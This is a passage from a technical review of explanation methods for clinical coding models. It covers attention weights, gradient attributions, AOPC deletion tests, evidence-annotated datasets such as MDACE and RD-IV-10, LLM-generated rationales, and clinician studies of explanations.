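| Integrated gradients | 0.74 | 0.19 | 0.02 and 0.04 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.76 | 0.18 | 0.02 and 0.03 |
| AttInGrad | 0.86 | 0.22 | 0.04 and 0.05 |

The scores are means over the ten training runs, and the last column shows the variation between runs. Input × gradient multiplies each token's input vector by the gradient and takes the length of the result. DeepLIFT compares each neuron's activity with its activity on a blank input and passes the differences back to the tokens.

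Attention is clearly much better than chance at identifying the tokens a prediction depends on. Masking the most attended tokens removed 82% of the probability on average, compared with 3% for random tokens. This is evidence against interpreting the debate about altered weights to mean that attention is arbitrary.

Attention also does better than the gradient methods on comprehensiveness, but worse on sufficiency. When the model had only the most attended tokens, it lost 29% of the probability on average, compared with 17% to 19% for the gradient methods. Edin and colleagues interpret a high sufficiency score as a sign that important tokens got low scores. Attention therefore finds some tokens that matter but ranks others too low.

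In this model, multiplying attention by its gradient gave slightly lower comprehensiveness than attention alone and about the same sufficiency. By the earlier argument, the product should have given a better ranking, because the gradient essentially supplies the factor $z \cdot t_j$ that an attention highlight leaves out. The match is only approximate, since Edin and colleagues ignored the sign of the gradient and their model rescales the averaged vector before the output. Still, the missing factor doesn't seem to be the main problem here.

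The main problem is more likely to be that attention weights apply to positions rather than words. Edin and colleagues found that attention often gave high scores to tokens without a letter or digit, such as asterisks and line breaks. The number of these tokens in the top five varied widely between training runs, and runs with more of them had much lower comprehensiveness (the correlation had a magnitude of 0.86). Input × gradient showed no such relation. Edin and colleagues suspect that the encoder stores information about the surrounding text at these positions. The training loss doesn't determine where it does so, so the positions can change from one run to the next.

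This would also explain why attention's comprehensiveness varied so much between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.08 compared with 0.01 for input × gradient. A hospital that trains only one model could get a score above or below the average by chance. This variation also makes Li and colleagues' single-run comparison of three models less reliable.

Attention rollout, which averages the heads and multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers, did far worse than the last layer's weights alone, so including more layers is evidently not enough by itself to improve the results.

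AttInGrad, Edin and colleagues' own proposal, is simpler. For a given code it scores token $j$ by

$$a_j \cdot \left\lVert x_j \odot \frac{\partial p}{\partial x_j} \right\rVert_2,$$

where $a_j$ is the attention weight, $x_j$ is the token's input vector before the encoder, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The second factor is the input × gradient score. A token has to do well on both measures to rank highly, so an asterisk with a large attention weight drops down the list if the output hardly responds to the asterisk itself. AttInGrad had the best comprehensiveness of all the methods, and its sufficiency was better than attention's, though slightly worse than that of the gradient methods. It needs a gradient for each code, which is cheap by comparison with LIME.

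LIME and KernelSHAP (a faster approximation of SHAP) took around 45 minutes per summary on a data-centre graphics processor. Edin and colleagues therefore ran them on only one of the trained models and compared their output only with human evidence. They didn't calculate comprehensiveness or sufficiency scores for either method, so the experiment doesn't show whether LIME and KernelSHAP are more faithful than attention.

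### Robustness training

Edin and colleagues also tested whether they could improve the model's explanations with three training methods intended to make it rely less on irrelevant tokens.

Input gradient regularisation adds a penalty to the training loss when small changes in the token vectors would change the loss a lot. Projected gradient descent searches for the small change to the vectors that harms the predictions most, then trains the model to predict correctly despite it. Token masking finds a small part of the input from which the model can still predict the codes and masks the rest, around 90% of the features. It then fine-tunes the model to give the same predictions with the masked note as with the full one. For comparison, another version of the model learned to place its attention on passages that human coders had marked as evidence.

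None of this changed the accuracy of the codes much. Comprehensiveness hardly moved either, and for attention it stayed between 0.82 and 0.85. The sufficiency scores changed more:

| Training | Attention | Input × gradient | AttInGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Input gradient regularisation | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Token masking | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Projected gradient descent | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
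| Attention trained on human evidence | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.34 |

The columns rise and fall together, which suggests that the models changed in how well they cope with a mostly masked note, and that this raised or lowered the scores of every explanation method. Input × gradient doesn't use the attention weights as scores, yet it still got worse when the model learned to attend to human evidence. The results therefore don't establish that the first two methods made attention more faithful or that training on human evidence made it less so.

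In discussing earlier work on robustness, Edin and colleagues call AOPC scores unsuitable for comparing different models. Yet they also report that AttInGrad on the token-masking model has less than half the sufficiency score of attention on the model trained with human evidence (0.18 against 0.42). That comparison changes both the explanation method and the model. Within the token-masking model, switching from attention to AttInGrad improves the score only from 0.24 to 0.18, and this is the difference due to the explanation method.

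### Making scores comparable between models

The trouble with comparing models is that each has its own highest and lowest possible AOPC, whatever the explanation. In *Normalized AOPC*, Edin and colleagues show this with models small enough to work out by hand. Two of them just add up four inputs, all equal to 1:

$$f_1 = 0.2x_1 + 0.3x_2 + 0.1x_3 + 0.4x_4, \qquad f_2 = 0.1x_2 + 0.7x_3 + 0.2x_4.$$

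The coefficients are the exact contributions, so ranking the inputs by coefficient explains either model perfectly. Removing the inputs of $f_1$ one at a time, largest coefficient first, lowers the output by a cumulative 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, an average of 0.75. For $f_2$, the output falls by 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, an average of 0.90. The score is better for $f_2$ only because that model relies mostly on one input.

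Another pair of models shows the effect of repetition. The first outputs 0.7 if either $x_1$ or $x_2$ is present, plus 0.3 if either $x_3$ or $x_4$ is. The second outputs 0.7 only if both $x_1$ and $x_2$ are present, plus 0.3 only if both $x_3$ and $x_4$ are. The first resembles a coding model that needs only one of two mentions of a disease. Because the first deletion has no effect on it, its best possible comprehensiveness is 0.6, compared with 0.925 for the second model. A model that can use either of two mentions therefore looks less well explained, even with the best possible explanation.

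The proposed remedy is to find the limits for each model and input and rescale the score between them:

$$\text{NAOPC} = \frac{\text{AOPC} - \text{lowest}}{\text{highest} - \text{lowest}}.$$

(This follows the paper's algorithm. The formula in the paper's text subtracts the highest value in the numerator, apparently by mistake.) Finding the exact limits requires trying every order of deletion, which is feasible for texts of up to about a dozen words. For longer texts, the group uses beam search, which builds the order one word at a time and keeps only the few best partial orders at each step.

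They tried this on twelve language models, using reviews, news articles and pairs of sentences, but no clinical text. On short reviews, the highest possible score was around 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be nearly perfect for the first and poor for the second. Normalising often changed which models seemed to have the most faithful explanations. On the news articles, the rankings of models by comprehensiveness before and after normalising had a Kendall correlation of only 0.25. The ranking of explanation methods within a model changed much less, with correlations between 0.81 and 0.99.

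This supports the comparison of attention with gradients in medical coding, because all the rows of that table come from the same type of model with the same training. The comparison of training methods is much less reliable. Li and colleagues' comparison of CAML, LAAT and PLM-ICD has a similar weakness, although it used a different score. LAAT may have lost the most precision because its attention was the most faithful, or because it relied on fewer words.

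Normalisation mattered less for longer texts. Edin and colleagues think this is because most deletions from a long text have no effect, and these many empty steps push all the scores towards the same values. The coding experiment avoided those steps by stopping at 100 tokens, so normalisation may still matter there, even though hospital notes are long.

Nobody seems to have normalised the scores of a coding model, and computing time is a likely reason. A text of 512 tokens took about ten minutes with the smallest useful beam. An average MIMIC-III summary has about four times as many tokens, and the number of model runs grows with the square of the length. Each code on each note would therefore take more than two and a half hours, and longer still because each run is slower on a longer text. Some datasets also needed a beam 200 times as wide. A researcher could limit the search to a shortlist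 of perhaps 100 tokens, but might miss evidence outside it.

### Is a cut note a fair test?

The main objection to deletion tests is that they give the model text unlike anything in its training data. A discharge summary with 1,800 of its 2,000 words deleted doesn't read like one written in 200 words. If the prediction falls, the cause may be the missing evidence or the unfamiliar input. Deletion can also change the meaning of the remaining text. Removing the first three words of "no evidence of pneumonia" leaves "pneumonia", which reads as a diagnosis.

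A text with words removed may look like nonsense to a person, but according to the normalisation paper, that alone is not a fault in the test, because faithfulness concerns the model and not the reader. The objection that such texts are strange matters only if the strangeness affects the model's output.

One response is to replace words with a mask token instead of deleting them. BERT-type models learn to fill in masked words during pretraining, so the token isn't new to them, and the other words keep their positions. Edin and colleagues used masking in both papers. Masking only partly solves the problem for a coding model, which learned to assign codes from complete notes. It isn't an option for CAML and LAAT, which never had that kind of pretraining.

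The random rankings in the coding experiment are better evidence against this objection, at least for comprehensiveness. If masking alone disrupted the predictions, masking up to 100 random tokens should have lowered the probability substantially too. It lowered it by only 3%, so the 82% fall from masking the tokens ranked highest by attention must come almost entirely from which tokens were masked.

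Sufficiency is harder to defend this way. The model receives at most 100 real tokens among thousands of masks, and the 92% fall in probability with random tokens could come from missing evidence, disruption from the masks, or both. Even so, the model kept more than 80% of its original probability when a gradient method chose the 100 tokens, so it can evidently use a mostly masked note if the right words are in it. It is still uncertain how much of the remaining 17% loss is due to the explanation and how much to the masks.

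Training a model on masked notes, as in the token-masking version, makes them less unfamiliar to it. Input × gradient still had the best sufficiency score of the three methods, followed by AttInGrad and then attention, as in the standard model. This is some evidence that attention's weaker sufficiency in the standard model isn't just an effect of unfamiliar input. But retraining produces a different model, so a hospital that retrains its system for the test can't assume that the result applies to the one it already uses.

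Wu and colleagues avoid cutting the text at all. They subtract one of the components that dictionary learning finds in a token's vector $t$:

$$\tilde t = t - f_i h_i,$$

where $h_i$ is the direction of the component and $f_i$ is its strength in that token. They then compare the fall in the probability of the most likely code with the total change in all the other codes. By this ratio, removing selected components from the most attended tokens did better than removing the whole tokens, because it disturbed the other codes less. This suits the case of the word "and", where the relevant content is in the vector and not in the word. But the altered vector may be just as unfamiliar to the rest of the model as a cut note would be, and a coder would learn which concept mattered without learning which words in the note supplied it.

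Another criticism is that deletion tests themselves use an established attribution method, occlusion, which scores a word by the effect of deleting it. They may therefore give higher scores to methods that resemble occlusion than to methods that are more faithful in some other sense. In the note that names hypertension twice, occlusion would give the highlighted mention a score of 0.02, although that mention alone is enough for a probability of 0.85. Anyone who considers the highlighted word a good explanation of the code has to reject the deletion score as a measure of the word's importance.

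## Agreement with human evidence, and use by coders and clinicians

A deletion test can show that a model relied on certain words, but a coder defending a code to an auditor needs words that support the code, and only people can judge whether they do. Researchers have either asked experts to rate a model's highlights or used software to compare the highlights with evidence that people marked in advance.

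### Ratings by experts

In Mullenbach and colleagues' evaluation, one physician rated snippets from CAML and simpler models, such as logistic regression, for only 100 predicted codes, a small sample for comparing models. If the physician found half of one model's snippets informative, the margin of error would be about plus or minus ten percentage points, so a lead of a few points over logistic regression could easily be due to chance. With only one rater, we also can't tell whether a second physician or a professional coder would have agreed.

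In *Can Current Explainability Help Provide References in Clinical Notes to Support Humans*, annotators graded each highlight as highly informative, informative or irrelevant to the predicted code. The scale has no grade for a misleading highlight. A rater could reasonably call "prostate cancer" highly informative for a code for a current cancer, even if the phrase appears under a heading for past illnesses.

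Every new model also produces new highlights, so experts have to repeat their review each time. *The Anatomy of Evidence* calls this kind of evaluation unsustainable and recommends using records with marked evidence instead.

### Two sets of marked records

Cheng and colleagues published the first such set, MDACE, in 2023. It covers 302 hospital admissions from MIMIC-III. One team of professional coders coded every admission and marked sufficient evidence, meaning enough text to justify each code. Another team coded 52 of the same admissions under different rules and marked complete evidence, meaning everything in the documents that supports each code.

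Li and colleagues built RD-IV-10 from MIMIC-IV by giving annotators 150 discharge summaries with the codes already assigned and asking them to highlight all the text that supports each code. The figures below cover only discharge summaries. MDACE has 354 of these, including 52 that both teams coded.

| | MDACE | RD-IV-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Discharge summaries | 354 | 150 |
| Annotators | Professional coders | Two people with medical degrees |
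| Codes per summary | 11.6 | 14.8 |
| Distinct codes | 1,195 | 989 |
| Marked spans | 4,992 | 5,391 |
| Spans per code | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Tokens per span | 2.1 | 5.4 |
| Average overlap with the original codes | 37% | 93% |

MDACE's codes overlap so little with the original ones because its coders coded each chart from scratch. They used ICD-10, and software then mapped their codes to ICD-9, the version in MIMIC-III. This matters when testing a model trained on the original labels. Li and colleagues found that, of the eight codes PLM-ICD ranked highest for each of these records, 78% were correct by the original labels but only 55% by MDACE's.

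The mismatch also affects tests of explanations. *The Anatomy of Evidence* compares highlights with human marks in 586 cases from 61 MDACE summaries. In 212 of these cases, one of the two models tested had not predicted the code. A highlight for such a code explains a low probability, and a coder using the software would never see it. When the model proposes a code that isn't in MDACE, the coder does see the highlight, but there are no human marks to compare it with.

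### Evidence that nobody marked

MDACE typically marks one span of evidence per code, even when the note contains several. Li and colleagues give the example of a patient with the code for long-term use of antiplatelet drugs. The only marked evidence is "plavix 75mg", in the list of medications on admission. The discharge list further down includes clopidogrel, the same drug under its generic name. A model that highlighted "clopidogrel" instead would score zero for this code, because the highlight would count as a false positive and the missing "plavix" as a false negative, although any coder would accept either.

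Using only the complete marks may not solve this, because the two MDACE teams disagree more than their instructions would predict. If both teams had followed their instructions perfectly, the sufficient evidence for a code would always be part of the complete evidence. *The Anatomy of Evidence* found 331 codes that both teams had assigned to the same document, and the sufficient evidence was a strict subset of the complete evidence for only 55. That count probably excludes codes for which both teams marked identical evidence, so the true rate of agreement may be higher.

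RD-IV-10 has twice as many spans per code, but it isn't complete either. One annotator marked all 150 summaries, and a second marked some of the codes in 13 of them as a check. The second annotator marked 80% of the tokens that the first marked, but the first marked only 44% of the tokens that the second considered evidence.

Overall agreement between annotators was an F1 of 53 out of 100 for tokens and 32 for whole spans. F1 combines precision, here the share of one person's marks that the other also made, with recall, the share of the other's marks that the first also made. The span figure understates agreement. In the examples that Li and colleagues print, a stray space after "MRSA UTI" and a missing full stop at the end of a long sentence both appear to have counted as disagreements. Even so, a model shouldn't be expected to match one annotator much better than another person with medical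 training does.

Some of the marks are questionable under the coding rules. For the code for long-term use of anticoagulants, the annotators marked "aspirin" and "Plavix" along with warfarin. Aspirin and Plavix are antiplatelet drugs, which have the separate ICD-10-CM code mentioned above. In another note, the annotators marked a sentence about a patient declining cardiac catheterisation as evidence for the antiplatelet code. Li and colleagues defend this as indirect support because it confirms the patient's complex cardiac history, but a coder seems unlikely to cite it.

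The two datasets also treat drugs differently. Li and colleagues count medications as evidence. *The Anatomy of Evidence* argues that a drug taken before admission may indicate a disease but shouldn't be the main explanation, and that a drug given after the diagnosis doesn't explain it. "Levothyroxine" is therefore a good highlight for hypothyroidism under the first view, while under the second a coder should look for the diagnosis itself. A model can't satisfy both views, so a low score may reflect a disagreement between people about what counts as evidence.

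About 8% of the codes on the RD-IV-10 summaries have no marked evidence because the annotators found none. Li and colleagues mostly blame errors by the hospital's coders. But the most common of these codes is a personal history of nicotine dependence, which a coder could have found in another document or anonymisation could have removed from the summary. *The Anatomy of Evidence* suggests anonymisation as the cause of a similar case for the same code, where the marked evidence is just "in the distant past".

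### How matching works, and what the number of words does to it

Software can compare highlights with the human marks by token or by span. An exact token match requires the same token at the same place in the note. A position-independent match requires only the same token, wherever it occurs. Span matching has the same two versions but requires the whole marked phrase and nothing more.

If an annotator marks "hypertension" in the history and the model highlights the same word in the discharge diagnoses, exact matching counts this as an error, while position-independent matching counts it as a success. Position-independent matching is fairer to the model here, but it can also count accidental matches. If the annotator marks "history of atrial fibrillation", a highlight on any "of" in the note counts as a match.

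All of these scores depend on how many tokens the display highlights. If people marked $G$ tokens for a code and the model highlights $K$ tokens, with $K$ larger than $G$, the best possible result is to include every marked token. Recall is then 1 and precision is $G/K$, so

$$F_1^{\max} = \frac{2G}{K+G}.$$

RD-IV-10 has about 13 marked tokens per code. With 200 highlighted tokens, even a perfect ranking would score only $26/213$, or 12%.

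### Attention compared with language models

Li and colleagues compared three kinds of rationale with the human marks on 64 summaries. The first came from the attention weights of CAML, LAAT and PLM-ICD. For the second, they gave large language models the note, a code and its description, and asked for the passages related to the code. The third came from entity linking, a simple baseline that uses an existing set of disease names and other medical terms that people had marked and linked to standard concepts.

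Their main results table describes the attention rationales as 200 tokens, but the counts in the appendix match selecting the top 10% of tokens separately for each code. The difference is small because the summaries average about 1,700 tokens, so 10% is about 170. The figures below use position-independent token matching. The values in the last column come from applying the formula above to the published counts or, where a method chose fewer tokens than people marked, from assuming perfect precision.

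| Source of the rationale | Tokens chosen | Precision | Recall | F1 | Best possible F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2-Flash | 18,935 | 26.7 | 61.9 | 37.3 | 60.2 |
| LLaMA-3.3 | 20,708 | 24.4 | 62.0 | 35.0 | 56.5 |
| Gemini 1.5-Pro | 37,197 | 15.9 | 72.3 | 26.0 | 36.0 |
| PLM-ICD attention | 120,777 | 4.8 | 56.4 | 8.8 | 15.7 |
| LAAT attention | 121,292 | 3.9 | 50.4 | 7.2 | 14.3 |
| CAML attention | 114,766 | 3.5 | 43.0 | 6.5 | 15.1 |
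| Entity linking | 4,292 | 8.9 | 4.7 | 6.1 | 68.9 |

Li and colleagues conclude that attention rationales "do not align with human explanations". The F1 scores, 8.8 for PLM-ICD and 37.3 for Gemini 2-Flash, support this less strongly than they appear to, because much of the gap comes from the length of the rationales. Gemini 2-Flash could choose how much text to mark, while Li and colleagues fixed PLM-ICD's rationales at more than six times as many tokens. At that length, even a perfect ranking of tokens could not have raised PLM-ICD's F1 above 15.7.

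The results for recall are different. PLM-ICD's attention found 56% of the marked tokens and Gemini found 62%. This comparison unfairly favors attention, because its longer selection includes more marked tokens by chance. A fair test would have both select the same number of tokens.

The closest available comparison uses the 50 most frequent codes and PLM-ICD's top 50 tokens. PLM-ICD scored 12.0 and Gemini 31.4. Given the published precision and recall, PLM-ICD could have scored at most about 29, which is still below Gemini. Its precision was only 7%, meaning that 93% of the distinct tokens it selected matched nothing the annotators had marked. Some of those tokens may be valid evidence that the annotators left out, but it is very unlikely that most of them are.

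Fifty tokens is also the smallest selection that Li and colleagues report. A display for coders might highlight only five or ten words, and attention could be much more precise for those than for its top fifty tokens. They describe PLM-ICD's highlights for one code, an inflammatory disorder of the scrotum, as "randomly distributed", but that is a single example.

The exact-match scores for attention are less reliable. When Li and colleagues increased PLM-ICD's selection from 10% of the text to 90%, exact recall rose only from 32% to 34%, although 90% of a note should contain roughly 90% of the marked tokens, however they are ranked. The number of correct tokens even fell at some steps, from 4,256 with 40% of the text to 4,015 with 60%, although the larger selection should include everything in the smaller one. The human marks and the model's tokens were probably misaligned in many notes.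 Position-independent matching is less sensitive to misalignment, and recall by that measure rose to 80%.

Entity linking did badly partly because the linked concepts often mapped to a different code from the one on the record, such as "repeated falls" when the hospital had coded a fall from slipping. Li and colleagues rank entity linking above attention, but it scored higher on only three of their four measures and did not on position-independent tokens.

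### Better prompts and shorter rationales

Language models' rationales improved a lot when Li and colleagues added examples of human marks to the prompt. They tested this on Gemini 2-Flash with the five most frequent codes, using between 11 and 55 summaries per code. For hypertension, the position-independent token F1 rose from 32 to 66. Recall only rose from 93% to 94%, so the gain came mostly from marking fewer tokens (152 instead of 411). The same model can therefore score twice as high on plausibility because it has learned how much annotators tend to mark.

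A model prompted with annotated examples may also learn the annotators' mistakes. For the code for long-term use of anticoagulants, the examples in the prompt included aspirin and Plavix, and F1 rose from 43 to 55. A professional coder who thinks those drugs belong under another code might consider the new rationales worse.

The high plausibility of Gemini's rationales is also no evidence of how a coding model works, because Gemini was given the code and searched for supporting text. If a hospital displayed these rationales beside PLM-ICD's predictions, coders would get useful references to the note, but a second network would be justifying predictions it didn't make, which Jacovi and Goldberg warn about.

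### Training models on marked evidence

A developer can also train the coding model to attend to the right text. Li and colleagues had too few human annotations for this, so they used rationales that Gemini 2-Flash had written for MIMIC-IV summaries. They added a term to PLM-ICD's training loss that penalises low attention weights on the tokens Gemini had marked and high weights elsewhere. The weights for a code still have to sum to 1, so with five marked tokens, the best the model can do is give each a weight of 0.2.

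The extra training barely changed coding accuracy or plausibility. On the 50 most frequent codes, micro-F1 fell from 73.4 to 73.3. For plausibility, position-independent F1 rose from 12.2 to 13.2 for the top 50 tokens and fell from 5.6 to 5.5 for the top 200. Each model was trained only once, so differences this small could be due to chance.

Another of their models does not use label-wise attention. It treats coding as named entity recognition, a standard task in which a program finds names in a text and assigns each to a class. Here the passages Gemini marked take the place of names, and the codes are the classes. The model proposes a code because it has found a passage for it, so every code comes with that passage as evidence.

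| Model, 50 most frequent codes | Macro-F1, coding | Micro-F1, coding | Exact span F1 | Position-independent token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLM-ICD, top 50 tokens | 61.1 | 68.2 | 4.1 | 12.0 |
| Entity recognition | 53.5 | 67.8 | 26.5 | 27.0 |
| Gemini 2-Flash | – | – | 18.2 | 31.4 |

The entity recognition model matched the human spans better than Gemini, which supplied its training labels. Li and colleagues think it learned consistent patterns from many notes and so found passages that Gemini sometimes missed. Its coding was nearly as good as PLM-ICD's by micro-F1 but almost eight points worse by macro-F1, which suggests that the gap was largest on the less frequent codes. All 50 codes are common, and the model would probably do worse on codes with only a few training notes. Li and colleagues trained it on 5,000 summaries, although it had done no better with 5,000 than with 3,000.

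### A more favourable result for highlighting

*The Anatomy of Evidence* reaches a much more positive conclusion about models based on PLM-ICD. In roughly 80% of the 586 cases, its best model highlighted at least one token that the coders had marked. This result is compatible with the low scores on RD-IV-10 because the two experiments differ in almost every respect.

The highlights came from AttInGrad, the product of attention and gradient scores, rather than from attention alone. AttInGrad had the best results for both faithfulness and plausibility in Edin and colleagues' earlier comparison on MDACE. The software highlighted every token that scored above a threshold, which the developers had tuned on other MDACE notes, so the number of highlighted tokens wasn't fixed.

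The measure is also less strict. It sorts cases into five types: exact, proximate, partial, no match and empty highlight. In an exact match, the highlight is identical to what the coder marked. In a proximate match, it overlaps every marked phrase and includes no tokens more than ten tokens away from one. A partial match is any other case with some overlap. Counting partial matches is reasonable because a coder only needs to look at the right part of the note, but the 80% therefore includes cases with a single correct token among several irrelevant ones. Exact matches were much rarer.

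Two of the researchers, who had basic medical knowledge, compared the model's highlights with the human marks by hand in the cases without any overlap. They judged that around half of these highlights had the same meaning as the human marks, usually because the model had highlighted another mention of the same thing. If professional coders agreed, nearly 90% of the highlights would contain something useful.

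The study compared one model trained on MDACE's human marks with one trained without them. The supervised model had more exact matches, fewer failures and fewer empty highlights, but the two models got the same type of match in 74% of cases. The supervised model correctly predicted 374 of the 586 codes, and the unsupervised model 379. Training on human marks therefore made the highlights modestly more plausible with little loss of accuracy. The comparison slightly understates the value of the marks, because the "unsupervised" model still used marked evidence to set its threshold.

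Each model was the best of ten training runs, chosen by the quality of its explanations. A hospital would more likely choose by coding accuracy and could get worse highlights as a result. Supervision may also make the explanations less faithful, though the deletion tests were inconclusive.

The errors would be useful to anyone designing a display. Both models missed the capitalised word "HYPERBILIRUBINEMIA", which the tokeniser had split into nine pieces. Some highlights covered only part of a word, such as "pirin" in "aspirin". Models often highlighted the same diagnosis in several places, which a coder may find thorough or annoying. The text highlighted for depression sometimes included "anxiety", which often accompanies depression but isn't evidence for it.

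Some codes are also much easier to find evidence for than others. The 133 passages that coders marked for hypertension contain only eight different phrases, while the 20 marked for a history of nicotine dependence contain 19. A search for known terms might find the evidence for hypertension as well as any attention layer, so a score averaged over all codes can make a sophisticated method look more useful than it is.

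### What clinicians say they want

Agreement with marked evidence is only a stand-in for usefulness, and asking users is more direct. Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026), in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, surveyed 39 nurses and physicians at two American academic health systems. The model in the study used vital signs, laboratory results and demographic data to predict whether a ward patient would die or need intensive care within 24 hours. The study involved no clinical notes or attention weights.

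Participants saw five patients, each with three kinds of explanation in random order. An attribution explanation scored each measurement by its contribution to the predicted risk. This kind is the most similar of the three to a highlighted note. A counterfactual explanation showed which measurements would have to change for the patient to fall below the high-risk threshold. A rule-based explanation listed conditions, such as a heart rate above 92, that were enough to keep the prediction high.

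After each explanation, participants rated from −2 to 2 how much they agreed that it had increased their trust in the model and their understanding of it. They could also revise their list of the five most important measurements.

| Average response | Attribution | Counterfactual | Rule-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increased trust in the model | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Increased understanding of the model | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
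| Understood the explanation | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Changes to the list of five | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.68 |

Participants rated attribution highest on every measure. The differences were small (about a fifth of a point for trust) but statistically significant after adjusting for participant, case and order. In a final questionnaire about each type in general, attribution was significantly ahead only for its influence on what participants considered important.

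The design may also have favoured attribution. The attribution explanation showed the five highest-scoring measurements, plus any that the other explanations used, and participants had to choose five measurements themselves. Because the explanation resembled an answer to the question, it could have influenced their choices.

The preferences are still useful to designers. About three quarters of participants wanted to see only the few most important features, and nearly half wanted more than one type of explanation together. Physicians considered explanations more important after using them, while nurses' opinions didn't change. Brown and colleagues suggest this is because nurses follow set protocols more often, so knowing why the model raised an alert makes less difference to what they do next.

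### Preference and performance

These responses cannot show whether clinicians made better decisions. All five patients were at high risk and the model flagged all five, so participants had no mistakes to catch. More trust is good only if the model is right. Brown and colleagues cite earlier work, including a study by Jacobs and colleagues, in which explanations led to worse decisions when the prediction was wrong.

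Din and colleagues reviewed 51 medical imaging studies in which healthcare professionals took part. According to Stan, Stiglic and Juarez (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare*, the review distinguishes favourable opinions of explanations from better diagnoses, and its findings are a reason not to treat clarity or confidence as proof of usefulness.

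The same distinction applies to coding. Suppose a program proposes eight codes per note and 78% are correct, as with PLM-ICD on the original labels. That gives about 6.2 correct codes and 1.8 wrong ones. If a coder without highlights rejects 5% of the correct codes and accepts 20% of the wrong ones, the result is 0.66 errors per note. If the coder with highlights rejects only 2% of the correct codes but accepts 40% of the wrong ones, because each now comes with a plausible phrase, the total rises to 0.83. The hospital would get worse codes, even though the coder would probably work faster and report more trust in the software.

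These acceptance rates are invented, and the effect could just as well go the other way. For example, a highlight on "no evidence of pneumonia" would help a coder reject the code for pneumonia immediately. Researchers have to measure the effect to find out. Stan and colleagues recommend comparing people's performance with and without explanations while keeping the predictions the same, and recording how often people detect errors, how often they rightly accept or reject advice, how long they take and how heavy the workload is.

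For attention, such a trial should also include a group that sees highlights from a plain search for the code's description and its synonyms. If coders did equally well with those, the benefit would come from having any pointer into a long note. The trial would also need professional coders working under the real rules, and enough wrong code proposals to measure over-reliance. A natural display to test would be one like the attention heat-maps that Gao and colleagues designed in 2024 to help coders follow a model's reasoning.

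### What a shared benchmark would need

Researchers can't run a trial for every new method, so they will still need records with the evidence marked. The most useful change would be to store the evidence for each code as a set of alternatives. For hypertension, "HTN" in the history could be one alternative and "hypertension" in the diagnoses another. For a history of prostate cancer, the heading and the disease would together form a single alternative, since neither is enough alone. Software could then compute one score for finding at least one complete alternative, which is what a coder needs, and another for finding all of them, which a developer needs when looking for everything a model might have used. A model would also no longer lose points for choosing "clopidogrel" over "plavix".

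Professional coders should mark the evidence for the same codes that the model learned to predict, following written rules about drugs and indirect evidence. At least two people should mark every note, so that readers can compare a model's score with human agreement. At the £10 per document that Li and colleagues paid, three annotators could mark 1,000 summaries for £30,000. Professional coders may well charge more, but a shared project could still afford them.

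A benchmark needs a separate label for codes that the summary does not support, ideally naming the document that does. The best explanation for such a code highlights nothing, but current scores give no credit for that. A benchmark also needs annotations for some plausible but wrong codes, including the passages that count against them. *The Anatomy of Evidence* recommends that researchers at least report how many wrong predictions they left out of their evaluation.

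Every method should highlight the same number of whole words, perhaps 5, 10 and 20. Published results should include the best possible score at each length, along with the scores for randomly chosen words and a simple term search. Results for rare codes should be reported separately, which will require many more records, since RD-IV-10 covers only 989 of the 7,942 codes in its parent dataset. Notes from the same admission must never appear in both the training and test sets, an easy mistake with MDACE because its two teams coded some of the same documents. Records from a second hospital would show whether the results depend on how doctors in Boston write.

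The benchmark should also come with trained models, so that researchers can delete the same highlighted words they compare with the human marks and measure how much the prediction changes. Edin and colleagues have already released 50 such models, from ten training runs for each of five methods. Researchers could then count how often a phrase that convinces coders has little effect on the prediction.

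## Explaining a whole model instead of one prediction

Even a perfect benchmark of marked evidence would only test explanations of single predictions. A hospital deciding whether to use a coding model would also want to know which words and topics lead the model to assign the code for hypothyroidism across all patients, and whether the same patterns raise the probability of other codes. It would also want to know whether the model sometimes assigns the code because of a phrase in the thyroid clinic's template, without any evidence of the disease. A global explanation should answer these questions. Huang and colleagues found methods they considered global in only five of 42 papers.

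Logistic regression on word counts shows what a complete answer looks like. The model computes

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = b + \sum_k w_k x_k,$$

where $x_k$ is the number of times word $k$ occurs in the note. The coefficient $w_k$ is the same for every patient, so a developer can sort the coefficients for a code and read off what the model uses. A template phrase with a large coefficient would be easy to spot. A neural network has no such list, because the effect of a word depends on the rest of the note.

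### Averaging attention over many notes

Averaging each word's attention weight over many notes is an obvious substitute for an explanation of the whole model, but the ranking of words depends on which notes the average includes. Suppose "levothyroxine" appears in 100 of 1,000 notes and gets a weight of 0.60 each time, while "and" appears in all of them and gets 0.08. Averaged over all the notes, "and" ranks higher, with 0.08 against 0.06. Averaging only over notes that contain the word puts "levothyroxine" first, but then a misspelling that occurs once with a weight of 0.90 would rank above both.

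Averaging attention weights across notes makes shortcuts especially easy to miss. If a note names the disease, the name may receive most of the attention and leave little for the template phrase. The phrase then matters only in the few notes that lack better evidence. If its weight is 0.02 in 95 notes and 0.70 in five, its average is only 0.054, and a reader who sees only the average would not suspect that the phrase may have decided those five predictions.

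The average also has the problems of the individual weights. They can't show whether a word counts for or against the code, and they may reflect content copied from other words.

Averages of other local scores also have problems. In *Concept-based model explanations for Electronic Health Records*, Mincu, Baur and colleagues (2020) studied a recurrent network that predicts acute kidney injury from measurements, prescriptions and other structured data in MIMIC-III. They ranked its inputs by occlusion and by gradients, averaging each score over patients and time. The two lists of 15 inputs have almost nothing in common except creatinine, the blood test that defines the injury. The top input is a warming blanket in one list and a vitamin capsule for kidney patients in the other. Mincu and colleagues caution that nobody has studied closely how these methods behave on such sparse and mixed data.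 However, a developer who saw only one list could easily mistake it for a description of the model.

Pooled attention can still look convincing because it gives a tidy list of words for each code. In *Beyond Label Attention*, Wu and colleagues collected the tokens with the most attention for each code and used a separate language model to measure how similar they were in meaning. The top two tokens had an average similarity of 0.42, higher than for any other method they tried. But this similarity doesn't show that the model's predictions depend on those words.

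### Five methods that one review counts as global

Huang and colleagues call a method global if it explains the model's entire predictive mechanism. The five papers they place in this category do quite different things.

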